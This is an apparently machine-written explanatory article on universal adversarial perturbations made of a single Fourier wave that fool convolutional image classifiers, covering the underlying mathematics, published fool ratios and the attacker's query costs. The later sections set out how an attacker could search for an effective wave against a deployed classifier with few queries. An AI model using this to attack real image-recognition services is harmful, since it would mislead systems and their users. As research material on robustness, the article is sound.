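# Universal single-Fourier-direction perturbations that fool deep convolutional networks

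## Background on image waves, convolutional networks and universal perturbations

A universal single-Fourier-direction perturbation is a faint striped pattern made of one sinusoidal wave across the whole picture. Adding the same pattern to different images changes an image classifier's answers on many of them. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, reported that such waves fool many convolutional networks, the kind of neural network that dominated computer vision through the 2010s. Researchers disagree about the cause. Tsuzuku and Sato base their explanation on the mathematics of convolution, while others start from the training images or treat waves as one case of a wider weakness to repeating patterns. The dispute draws on signal processing, linear algebra, and a 2016 result about patterns that work on nearly every image.

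### Images as sums of waves

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image therefore has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

An image can be described by the brightness of each pixel, or by how much it contains of each striped pattern in a fixed set. In *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, Fleet and Jepson (2005) call this a change of basis, because it changes the coordinates but not the image. The striped patterns are Fourier basis functions, or waves for short. Each wave has a horizontal frequency i and a vertical frequency j, which are the numbers of full cycles it completes from left to right and from top to bottom.

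Take a grid of N × N pixels and let x(m, n) be the brightness in column m and row n, counting both from 0. At that pixel the wave (i, j) has the value

exp(2π√−1 · (im + jn)/N),

and the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform assigns to the wave the coefficient

S(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · exp(−2π√−1 · (im + jn)/N).

The formula compares the image with the wave at each pixel and adds up the agreement, so a wave whose stripes are strong in the image gets a large coefficient. To recover the original image exactly, one multiplies each wave by its coefficient, adds up all N² of them and divides by N². This works because the waves are orthogonal, meaning that the product of one wave with the conjugate of a different one sums to zero over the grid, so each coefficient measures only its own wave. MIT's signal processing lecture *2D Fourier Transforms 1* (2025) gives the example of a fingerprint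 with about 40 ridges, whose transform stands out at frequencies near 40.

On an 8 by 8 grid i and j each run from 0 to 7, which makes 64 waves for 64 pixels. Some of them look like this:

| Wave (i, j) | Appearance on the 8 by 8 grid (real part) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Flat grey, with no stripes |
| (1, 0) | One cycle from left to right, so vertical bands |
| (0, 2) | Two cycles from top to bottom, so horizontal bands |
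| (1, 1) | Diagonal bands |
| (4, 0) | Columns alternating light and dark, pixel by pixel |
| (4, 4) | A checkerboard |
| (7, 0) | The same bands as (1, 0) |

The wave (0, 0) is the zero frequency. Its coefficient is the sum of all the pixels, which is proportional to the image's average brightness, and a constant image has no other component. In the last row of the table, seven cycles sampled at eight points give the same brightness values as one cycle. The finest pattern is therefore at index 4, halfway along, and the indices near 0 and 7 both correspond to broad bands. A plot that starts from (0, 0) in the corner, as Tsuzuku and Sato's do, therefore has its high frequencies in the middle. Many other plots put the zero frequency in the middle and the high frequencies at the edge, so the two kinds are easy to confuse.

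### Why waves come in pairs, and what a shift does

The waves defined above take complex values, since exp(√−1 · θ) = cos θ + √−1 · sin θ, but pixel values must be real. Adding the wave's complex conjugate, cos θ − √−1 · sin θ, cancels the imaginary part and leaves an ordinary cosine, 2 cos θ. On an N × N grid, the conjugate of the wave (i, j) is the wave (N − i, N − j), where an index of N is treated as 0. For example, on the 8 × 8 grid, the conjugate of (1, 2) is (7, 6).

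Tsuzuku and Sato prove that an image is real-valued exactly when S(i, j) is the complex conjugate of S(N − i, N − j) for every i and j. If every x(m, n) is real, conjugating the sum that defines S only flips the sign in the exponent, which has the same effect as replacing i and j by N − i and N − j. This proves one direction of the rule. Of the 64 waves on the small grid, four are their own partners, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), and have one real coefficient each. The other 60 form 30 pairs, each with one free complex coefficient, worth two real numbers. The total is 4 + 60 = 64 real numbers, as many as there are pixels. Adding "one wave" to a photograph always means adding a conjugate pair. This is why, in an exercise from the MIT lecture, (3, −4) and (−3, 4) are both correct answers for the same striped picture.

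Shifting the whole image a columns to the right and b rows down, with wraparound at the edges, multiplies each coefficient S(i, j) by exp(−2π√−1 · (ia + jb)/N). This factor has magnitude 1, so the amount of each wave stays the same and only its phase, the position of its light and dark bands, changes. For example, shifting the wave (1, 0) by two columns on an 8 by 8 grid moves it a quarter of a cycle, which turns a cosine into a sine. Apart from its phase, a shifted wave is still the same wave, which is not true of a picture of a cat or most other patterns.

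### The parts of a convolutional network

The central component of a convolutional network is the convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. In a worked example from *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a filter of 5 × 5 × 3 weights combines 75 image values, plus a constant, into each output number. Ten such filters, with padding that preserves the image size, turn a 32 × 32 colour image into ten 32 × 32 grids, called feature maps. The ten filters have 760 adjustable numbers in total, while a layer that connected every input to every output separately would have more than 31 million.

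A convolutional layer needs few weights because it uses the same ones everywhere, which also means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A fully connected network lacks this property. The chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that scrambling the pixels of every training image in the same way would leave such a network's accuracy unchanged, though the pictures would look like static to a person.

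The filter extends past the edge of the image when it reaches the border. Practical networks usually surround the image with zeros. Mathematical treatments often wrap the filter around to the opposite edge instead, which makes the layer a circulant matrix that can be described exactly in terms of waves.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows a convolution. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear map. A network of convolutions, ReLUs and average pooling is still piecewise linear, so for changes to an image too small to switch any ReLU on or off, it acts exactly as a linear map plus a constant.

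Stride is the distance the filter moves at each step. On a 7 × 7 input, a 3 × 3 filter gives a 5 × 5 output with stride 1 and a 3 × 3 output with stride 2. Networks use larger strides to shrink their feature maps so that later units can draw on more of the image. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* calculates that with stride 1 throughout, a network would need over a hundred 3 × 3 layers before a unit covered a 224 × 224 image.

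Pooling shrinks a feature map without learned weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and average pooling keeps the mean. For a block holding 1, 1, 5 and 6, max pooling gives 6 and average pooling gives 3.25. Average pooling is a convolution with equal weights and a stride, so an argument about linear layers covers it. The argument doesn't cover max pooling, which is not linear.

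The final classifier is usually one or more fully connected layers that turn the last feature maps into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Li and colleagues date the dominance of convolutional networks to roughly 2012–2020, after which transformers, a different design, took over much of vision. Convolutional networks are still widely used.

### Singular vectors and singular values

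A linear map can stretch some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long and points in the same direction, but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches inputs in other directions by factors between 1 and 3. The input (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), which is √5, or about 2.24, times as long. The directions of most and least stretching, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the matrix's singular vectors, and the corresponding stretch factors, 3 and 1, are its singular values.

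Every matrix has such a set of mutually orthogonal input directions, called the right singular vectors, whose outputs are also orthogonal. The output directions are called the left singular vectors. A small change to the input changes the output most when it is in the input direction with the largest singular value. The singular vectors of this matrix, viewed as images two pixels wide, are the flat image and the single alternation of light and dark, which are the only two waves that fit.

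Large stretching is only a warning sign for a classifier, because a perturbation can change the feature maps considerably without changing the top-scoring class.

### Measuring a perturbation and its effect

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to change a classifier's answer but not a person's. Two measures of its size are common. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it depends on how widely the change is spread as well as on its peak.

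Patterns can rank differently by ℓ∞ size than by ℓ2 size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 10, up or down, gives an ℓ∞ size of 10 and an ℓ2 size of about 3,880. A smooth cosine wave that peaks at 10 has the same ℓ∞ size but an ℓ2 size of about 2,740, because most of its values lie below the peak. Papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1 write the same ℓ∞ size as 10/255.

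The usual measure of a perturbation's effect in this literature is the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was right. The error rate is the share of images with a wrong label, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and a perturbation changes 30 labels: 24 from right to wrong, 2 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong label to another. The fool ratio is 30%, while the error rate rises by 22 percentage points, from 20% to 42%.

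Some perturbations cannot reach a fool ratio of 100%. If a perturbation drives every image into the same one of ten equally common classes, the images already in that class keep their label, so the fool ratio is 90%.

### One pattern for many images

Attackers computed early adversarial perturbations by solving a new optimisation problem for each image, using full knowledge of the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed pattern could fool a network on most images. They defined a universal perturbation as a vector v of size at most ξ such that, for a randomly drawn image x, the predicted labels of x and x + v differ with probability at least 1 − δ.

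Their algorithm builds v up from nothing, over a set of sample images:

1. Start with v equal to zero and take the first image.
2. If adding the current v already changes the network's label for that image, move on to the next one.
3. If not, find the smallest extra change that pushes the perturbed image over the boundary into another class, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the size limit, bring it back. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 10 this means cutting every value to between −10 and 10; under an ℓ2 limit it means shrinking the whole pattern.
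5. Go through the images again, several times if necessary, until v changes the labels of the desired share of them.

The third step takes the most computation, and it requires access to the network because the attacker must locate the boundary near each image. The procedure also requires images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 from the training set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and tested the finished patterns on the 50,000 validation images. They limited the size of the patterns to 2,000 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞, each about 4% of the size of a typical image by the same measure.

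| Network | Fool ratio, ℓ2 limit 2,000 | Fool ratio, ℓ∞ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These networks are now outdated, but the result shaped later work. Random noise was much less effective, and random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. The algorithm also needed little data. A pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images. Patterns also transferred between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels on each of the other five. An attacker therefore didn't need access to the exact target, but still needed some trained network to compute the pattern on.

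To explain why universal perturbations exist, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many images, scaled these perturbations to equal length, and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell off much faster than those of a matrix with random columns, which means that the perturbations for different images lie largely in one small subspace. A random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed nearly 38% of labels on new images, almost four times as many as a random vector from the whole space.

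So images share a small number of vulnerable directions, but this doesn't explain what those directions look like or why a network should have them. The 2016 patterns are intricate textures that differ from one run of the algorithm to the next, so it is hard to learn much by glancing at them. Tsuzuku and Sato's attack instead adds a single plain wave, which anyone could draw from two whole numbers and a size, without a model, gradient or training image. It remains to be explained why such a simple pattern should have a similar effect.

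## The attack with a single wave and how often it changes predictions

Tsuzuku and Sato call their method the single Fourier attack (SFA). How it builds the wave matters later, because other groups built and measured their waves slightly differently.

### How the attack builds its pattern

The attacker chooses a wave (i, j) and a number ε that sets its strength. For each colour channel of the image, the algorithm then does two things:

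1. It adds ε · [(1 + √−1) · wave(i, j) + (1 − √−1) · wave(N − i, N − j)].
2. It cuts every resulting pixel value back to the range from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

The second wave is the conjugate of the first, and 1 − √−1 is the conjugate of 1 + √−1, so the imaginary parts cancel. To see what remains, write θ for 2π(im + jn)/N, the wave's angle at the pixel in column m and row n. The sum in brackets becomes

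(1 + √−1)(cos θ + √−1 · sin θ) + (1 − √−1)(cos θ − √−1 · sin θ) = 2 cos θ − 2 sin θ = 2√2 · cos(θ + 45°).

The pattern is therefore an ordinary cosine, shifted by an eighth of a cycle. The factor 2√2 and the factor 1/N in Tsuzuku and Sato's definition of a wave only rescale it. Their experiments fix the ℓ∞ size of the finished pattern, for example at 10/255. On an 8 × 8 grid, the wave (1, 0) with an amplitude of 10 brightness levels changes the eight columns by about 7, 0, −7, −10, −7, 0, 7 and 10, and every row is the same.

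With the 45-degree shift, all N² frequencies give patterns that have equal ℓ2 size and are mutually orthogonal. Without it, the sizes would differ for the four waves that are their own partners, such as the checkerboard. For these waves sin θ is zero at every pixel, so a pure sine would vanish and a pure cosine would have twice the summed squares of the others. Choosing (N − i, N − j) instead of (i, j) moves the stripes by a quarter of a cycle, which gives a separate pattern, so a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 different patterns to test.

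All colour channels receive the same values, so the stripes are light and dark without a tint. The clipping in the second step can only shrink the change. For example, if the wave adds 10 levels to a pixel at 250, the pixel stops at 255.

Tsuzuku and Sato also used a signed variant, SSFA, because they found it sometimes worked better. It keeps only the sign of the cosine, so every pixel moves up or down by the full allowed amount and the soft stripes become hard-edged. The ℓ∞ size stays the same, but the ℓ2 size grows by about 41%. SSFA is not strictly an attack with a single wave, because a hard-edged wave also contains weaker waves at odd multiples of the original frequency.

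### Mapping the sensitive frequencies

Tsuzuku and Sato tested every frequency to find out which ones a network is sensitive to. For each frequency, they drew a random batch of images, ran the network on it with and without the wave, and recorded the fool ratio. Plotting these ratios on a grid gives a Fourier heat map.

They made the maps for six datasets. Five contain small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). On these they trained four kinds of convolutional network:

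- LeNet, a small design from the 1990s
- VGG, a plain stack of convolutions
- Wide ResNet, in which skip connections add a layer's input to its output
- DenseNet, which passes the output of each layer to many later ones

The sixth dataset was ImageNet, with 224 × 224 inputs, and the networks tested on it were ResNet-50, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a DenseNet. The waves had an ℓ∞ size of 10/255 on the two CIFAR datasets, 20/255 on ImageNet and 30/255 on the other three.

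Except on MNIST, most of the maps had bright patches, where neighbouring frequencies all fooled the network, though a fully connected network mostly lacked them. For VGG and Wide ResNet, the most effective waves changed nearly 90% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, which is close to what random guessing would give. Because the patterns are orthogonal, Tsuzuku and Sato conclude that the networks are vulnerable in hundreds of independent directions that do not depend on the image.

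As a control, they ran the same test but changed a single pixel instead of adding a wave. They raised the pixel by the full range, 255/255, and clipped the result, which turns that pixel white. The fool ratio was almost 0% in every setting.

This control is more informative on CIFAR than on ImageNet. On CIFAR, a wave at 10/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 across the three channels. Turning a black pixel white is a similar change, with an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.7, though clipping makes the change smaller for pixels that start out lighter. On ImageNet, a wave at 20/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 21.5, more than twelve times the largest possible single-pixel change, so the control cannot separate the effect of the wave's shape from that of its greater size. Random noise is a better comparison because it covers the whole image, as a wave does.

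### Fool ratios on small images

For the main test, Tsuzuku and Sato took the frequency with the highest fool ratio in each heat map and applied that single wave to every image. They compared it with random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. The table gives the wave's fool ratio, with the noise's fool ratio in brackets.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
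| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 63.3% (5.0%) | 82.3% (8.1%) | 72.2% (6.8%) | 50.7% (5.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 83.4% (13.0%) | 93.7% (26.4%) | 95.8% (25.9%) | 72.3% (22.5%) |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 64.9% (3.1%) | 90.8% (5.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 50.5% (4.6%) |
| MNIST, 30/255 | 0.4% (0.1%) | 90.2% (55.8%) | 0.1% (0.0%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |

On CIFAR-10, the wave changed at least nine times as many labels as the noise. If the noise was uniform between its limits, its ℓ2 size was about 18% smaller than the wave's, a difference far too small to explain the gap. The best result for a ten-class dataset is also close to 90%, which is roughly the largest share of labels a pattern can change by pushing every image into one class.

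The table's CIFAR-10 figures for Wide ResNet and VGG are lower than the peaks of nearly 90% in their heat maps. This is expected, because each peak is the highest of 1,024 estimates, each from a single batch of images. Some of its height is therefore due to luck, which makes the table's figures the more reliable ones.

The attack failed almost completely on MNIST for three of the four networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the networks learn the true signal better there because the digits are uniform and easy to classify. On the fourth network, Wide ResNet, the attack changed 90.2% of predictions, but noise alone changed more than half, so the result is weak evidence that the network is sensitive to waves in particular.

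On SVHN, the wave and the noise both changed 0.0% of VGG's predictions, which is odd because the noise changed 3 to 5% for the other three networks. A network that gave every image the same label would produce this result, so training may have failed. Tsuzuku and Sato do not discuss the case and give no accuracies on clean images that could settle it, so it would be unwise to count it as an example of robustness.

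They suggest that LeNet and DenseNet were generally harder to fool because max pooling falls outside the linear analysis and mixes frequencies. This explanation is doubtful, because the standard VGG also uses max pooling, while the standard DenseNet shrinks its feature maps between blocks with average pooling. On Fashion-MNIST, which the table omits, LeNet was the hardest to fool, at 12.5%, and VGG the easiest, at 83.7%.

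### One wave against four ImageNet networks

The ImageNet test was harder because Tsuzuku and Sato used a single wave against all four networks. They averaged the four heat maps and chose the frequency with the highest average. For comparison, they used the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed in 2016, choosing the most effective one for each network.

| Pattern and ℓ∞ size | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
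|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave (SFA), 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Signed wave (SSFA), 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best 2016 perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Single wave (SFA), 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Signed wave (SSFA), 20/255 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

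At 10/255 the wave changed between a third and a half of all labels, roughly four times as many as the noise. Tsuzuku and Sato call this comparable to the 2016 perturbations, which overstates the result, since the wave's rates were 11 to 19 percentage points lower. They did not test those perturbations at 20/255 because they thought that simply scaling them up would favour their own method. There are therefore no 2016 figures to compare with the wave's higher rates at that size.

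The 2016 perturbations do much worse here than in the original experiments, where perturbations of the same size fooled the networks on 78 to 94% of images. Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own copies of the networks and added normalisation layers to VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, so the 2016 perturbations were tested on networks they had not been computed for. The wave had an advantage because its frequency came from heat maps of the networks under attack. A universal perturbation computed on these four networks would probably have beaten the wave by more.

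Taking the sign raised the fool ratio in six of the eight comparisons, by a large margin for GoogLeNet. It slightly reduced the ratio for ResNet-50 and DenseNet at 20/255, even though the signed pattern has a larger ℓ2 norm, so the extra energy evidently does not always help.

### A concurrent finding with larger waves

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, while studying why some training methods protect networks against some kinds of image damage but not others. They found waves that raised a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from about 24% on clean images to above 90%. They cite Tsuzuku and Sato's paper as concurrent work with the same observation.

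An error rate above 90% looks far worse than the 38.7% fool ratio that Tsuzuku and Sato measured on a ResNet-50, but the waves were also much larger. One group gives ℓ∞ sizes and the other ℓ2 sizes, so a comparison needs a conversion. The average of a squared cosine is half its squared amplitude. Over the N × N pixels of one channel, a wave of amplitude A therefore has an ℓ2 size of

v = A · N/√2, which gives A = √2 · v/N.

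This holds for all but the four waves that are their own partners.

The size v applies to each colour channel separately, because Yin and colleagues define each wave as a two-dimensional grid with an ℓ2 size of 1, multiply it by v, and perturb every channel independently. The documentation of their code, *frequency analysis*, is consistent with this, because its arrays of waves have a height and a width but no colour dimension. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis, 2022) also scales the wave to a given ℓ2 size before adding it to each channel, and describes its waves and Yin's as exactly equivalent. If v covered all three channels together, the converted amplitudes would be smaller by a factor of √3.

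| Experiment | ℓ2 size per channel | Wave amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, Tsuzuku and Sato | 0.89 | 10/255 |
| CIFAR, Soklaski and colleagues, smallest size | 1 | 11/255 |
| CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues | 4 | 45/255 |
| ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato, smaller size | 6.2 | 10/255 |
| ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato, larger size | 12.4 | 20/255 |
| ImageNet, Yin and colleagues, main heat map | 15.7 | 25/255 |
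| ImageNet, Yin and colleagues, error above 90% | 24 | 39/255 |
| ImageNet, Yin and colleagues, appendix heat map | 40 | 64/255 |

The waves behind the 90% figure were about four times as strong as Tsuzuku and Sato's at 10/255 and about twice as strong as those at 20/255. They span about 77 of the 255 brightness levels from the lightest stripe to the darkest, so the stripes are easy to see. When Yin and colleagues describe the attack as content-preserving, they mean that the subject of the picture survives despite the visible stripes.

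The results are closer when the perturbations are closer in size. Yin and colleagues report that some waves with an amplitude of 25/255 reduce accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to below 30%, so at least 46% of all images must have gone from a right label to a wrong one. The fool ratio would be higher, because some images that were already misclassified would also have changed label. This is consistent with the fool ratio of 68.5% that Tsuzuku and Sato measured at 20/255 on the same type of network.

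The results agree more closely on CIFAR. Soklaski and colleagues trained their own networks and tested every wave on a Wide ResNet. At an amplitude of 11/255, the worst wave produced an error rate of 83% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100. Tsuzuku and Sato's fool ratios for a Wide ResNet at 10/255 were 82.3% and 93.7%. The error rate and the fool ratio should be nearly the same on CIFAR-10, because the network got only 5.7% of clean images wrong.

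The groups also coloured their waves differently. Yin and colleagues gave the wave a random sign in each colour channel, so red might rise where green falls, and the stripes are usually tinted. Two images can therefore receive different versions of the same wave. Tsuzuku and Sato added exactly the same pattern to every image, so only their perturbation is strictly universal. Soklaski and colleagues tested both kinds.

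### Which frequencies do the damage

The two 2019 papers seem to disagree about which waves are harmful. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found the networks most sensitive to middle frequencies, also sensitive to low ones, and relatively robust to high ones. Yin and colleagues wrote that a normally trained network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Their plots have the low frequencies in the centre, unlike Tsuzuku and Sato's.

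Much of the disagreement on ImageNet comes from how much of the spectrum each group shows. The main ImageNet heat map in Yin and colleagues' paper covers only the central 63 × 63 frequencies out of 224 × 224, or about 8%. The finest horizontal or vertical stripes it covers repeat 31 times across the image, about once every 7 pixels, while the finest possible stripes repeat 112 times. So "all but the lowest" frequencies on that map are ones Tsuzuku and Sato would call low to middle.

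An appendix to Yin and colleagues' paper shows the whole ImageNet spectrum for waves with an amplitude of 64/255. They describe an error rate of at least 95% in a large area around the centre, where the low frequencies are. So low- and middle-frequency waves again do the most damage, even at more than three times the strength that Tsuzuku and Sato used for their map. On ImageNet, both accounts fit a pattern in which the broadest stripes do little, somewhat finer ones do the most damage, and the effect weakens towards the finest.

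On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues did plot every frequency, using 1,000 test images, and the normally trained network failed on all but the lowest. Here the strength of the waves explains more. Their amplitude was 45/255, against 10/255 for Tsuzuku and Sato, who saw distinct patches. Soklaski and colleagues measured the same kind of network at several strengths, which shows how one picture turns into the other. These are their error rates on CIFAR-10 for a network with standard training:

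| Wave amplitude | Average over all waves | Worst wave |
|---|---|---|
| 11/255 | 24% | 83% |
| 23/255 | 46% | 88% |
| 34/255 | 60% | 90% |
| 45/255 | 68% | 90% |

At the smallest size, a typical wave changes a modest share of predictions and a few waves change a very large share, so a heat map has bright patches on a darker background. At the largest size, the most effective wave has little room to change more predictions, but the average wave changes nearly three times as many as at the smallest size, so most of the map is bright. A heat map made with strong waves therefore doesn't show clearly which frequencies a network is most sensitive to, and maps made with faint waves are better for testing explanations of the weakness.

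### The frequencies in other adversarial perturbations

If networks are particularly vulnerable to some frequencies, other attacks might be exploiting them without being designed to. Tsuzuku and Sato checked this for the universal perturbations of 2016. They computed the Fourier transform of the perturbations for six networks and plotted how much of each wave each perturbation contained. Random noise contains all frequencies in about equal amounts, but the perturbations resembled the ImageNet heat maps, with more weight at low and middle frequencies, although the heat maps came from different networks.

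They then did the same for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs the network's gradients and makes a new perturbation for each image. It computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of its error, and then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Averaged over the test images, these perturbations had most of their weight at the frequencies that were bright in the same networks' heat maps. Those frequencies varied with the dataset and architecture and were not always high. Tsuzuku and Sato take this as evidence against the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency noise.

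Both comparisons are visual, and Tsuzuku and Sato give no number for how well the plots match. The FGSM result is also limited evidence about universal patterns, because averaging magnitudes ignores phase. Two images could need the same stripes in opposite positions and still add to the same bright spot, but a universal wave has to work with its stripes in one position for every image.

Results from other attacks are mixed. Yin and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one large one. For a normally trained network, the resulting perturbations were spread evenly across all frequencies. They explain that such statistics are hard to interpret because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes universal patterns optimised within chosen frequency bands,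 using 10,000 ImageNet training images. A pattern limited to middle and high frequencies fooled 91.7% of validation images, 7.5 points more than an ordinary universal perturbation, and was harder to see. High frequencies can therefore fool networks on ImageNet when an attacker combines many waves, even though a single high-frequency wave is a comparatively weak attack.

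## What the attacker needs to know about the target network

Tsuzuku and Sato present the single Fourier attack as a black-box attack, which needs neither the target's weights nor its gradients. Yin and colleagues describe adding a wave as a "single query" attack. These descriptions cover very different amounts of access, since an attacker may send the target thousands of test images to find a good frequency or may pick one beforehand and never test it. The high fool ratios for faint waves on small images come from searching for a frequency with test images.

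### Finding the frequency from predicted labels

The attacker wants the frequency (i, j) with the highest fool ratio on the kind of images the target normally receives. The attacker can measure fool ratios by querying the target, as Tsuzuku and Sato did to make their heat maps. This requires some suitable images to send and the target's predicted labels, but not its confidence scores or training data.

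The search has two unknowns, both whole numbers. A general universal perturbation for a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 adjustable values, so nobody could try every one, but it is possible to try every wave. An N × N image has N² index pairs. An attacker who thinks the position of the stripes matters little can test just one of (i, j) and (N − i, N − j). Allowing for the four waves that are their own partners, that leaves (N² − 4)/2 + 4 distinct frequencies when N is even. With a batch of 100 images, for example, the costs are:

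| Image size | Index pairs | Queries for all pairs | Distinct frequencies | Queries for distinct frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 514 | 51,400 |
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 5,017,600 | 25,090 | 2,509,000 |

Labeling the unperturbed images adds only 100 queries if the attacker uses the same images for every frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato's procedure draws a new batch for each frequency, which doubles the total. They consider brute force fast enough, which is true for a network on the attacker's own computer. Against a service that charges for queries or limits their number, a search that needs millions of queries would be expensive and easy to notice.

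An attacker can use fewer queries by accepting a less precise search. A measured fool ratio of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 images and 16 points with 10, so ten images are usually enough to tell a wave that changes 80% of labels from one that changes 10%. Any effective wave will do, and Tsuzuku and Sato found hundreds on CIFAR. If 200 of the 1,024 waves were good enough, eleven drawn at random would include at least one of them about 91% of the time, and testing all eleven on 100 images would take about 1,200 queries.

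Tsuzuku and Sato also suggest Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the fool ratios measured so far and uses it to choose the next frequency, favouring those where the predicted ratio is high or very uncertain. It works best when neighbouring frequencies have similar fool ratios, because each measurement then helps predict the ones around it. The bright patches in the heat maps suggest that this is the case for single waves. But Tsuzuku and Sato did not run such a search, and there seems to be no published measurement of how many queries it would save for single waves. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives query counts for universal attacks with other patterns, but these can't be assumed to hold for single waves.

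Other universal attacks also need only the network's predicted labels. *Universal Decision-Based Black-Box Perturbations* (2018) describes an iterative algorithm that uses them to build universal perturbations for CIFAR-10 images. The single-wave attack needs the same access, but its search space is unusually small.

### Attacking without a search

In Yin and colleagues' "single query" attack, the only query is the perturbed image, which they contrast with methods that use thousands of queries to find a small perturbation. Whether one query is enough depends on the strength of the wave. At 39/255, Yin and colleagues knew which waves were most harmful because they had measured them, and an attacker without those measurements would have to guess. Guessing is easier at 64/255, where almost any wave in a large low-frequency area works. Yin and colleagues note that subtler waves suffice if the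 attacker can make more queries.

In Soklaski and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, searching for the worst wave helped the attacker more at a low amplitude than at a high one. An attacker who picks a frequency at random can expect the average error rate over all waves, which was 24% at an amplitude of 11/255. Finding the worst wave added 59 percentage points at that amplitude, but only 22 points at 45/255. An attack with a faint wave and no information about the target is therefore fairly weak.

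An attacker could improve on a random guess by reusing a frequency that worked on other networks. Tsuzuku and Sato's ImageNet test comes closest to this case, but they chose the wave using heat maps of the same four networks they then attacked. The test shows that one wave can work on several architectures, but not that the wave transfers to an architecture that wasn't used to choose it.

A fairer test would choose the frequency from three of the heat maps and try it on the fourth network. The result might well be similar, because the ImageNet networks were all most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. But all four were trained on ImageNet, so the test still wouldn't cover a target trained on other images. Soklaski and colleagues don't cover that case either, because they looked for the worst wave on each network separately.

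An attacker who fixes a frequency in advance also needs some idea of how the target prepares its images. Resizing a whole image preserves the number of cycles across it, but cropping reduces it. If a service crops a 256-pixel image to its central 224 pixels, only 28 of a wave's 32 cycles reach the network. Such a small error may barely weaken the attack, since neighbouring frequencies tend to have similar effects. Alignment matters less, because shifting a wave changes only its phase.

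### Universal attacks computed on a substitute

Attackers who cannot query the target usually compute a perturbation on a substitute network whose weights they have, and rely on it to fool the target too. This takes more preparation than generating a single Fourier wave, but recent results are considerably better.

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, introduced a method called PSP-UAP that uses a substitute's weights but no images:

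1. Add the unfinished perturbation to random noise.
2. Cut out pieces of the result, enlarge them to full size and use them in place of photographs. Rotate, rescale or shuffle them at random.
3. Adjust the perturbation to make the substitute's convolutional layers respond more strongly to these pieces, giving more weight to pieces that the perturbation has so far affected least.
4. Repeat up to 10,000 times, keeping the ℓ∞ size within 10/255.

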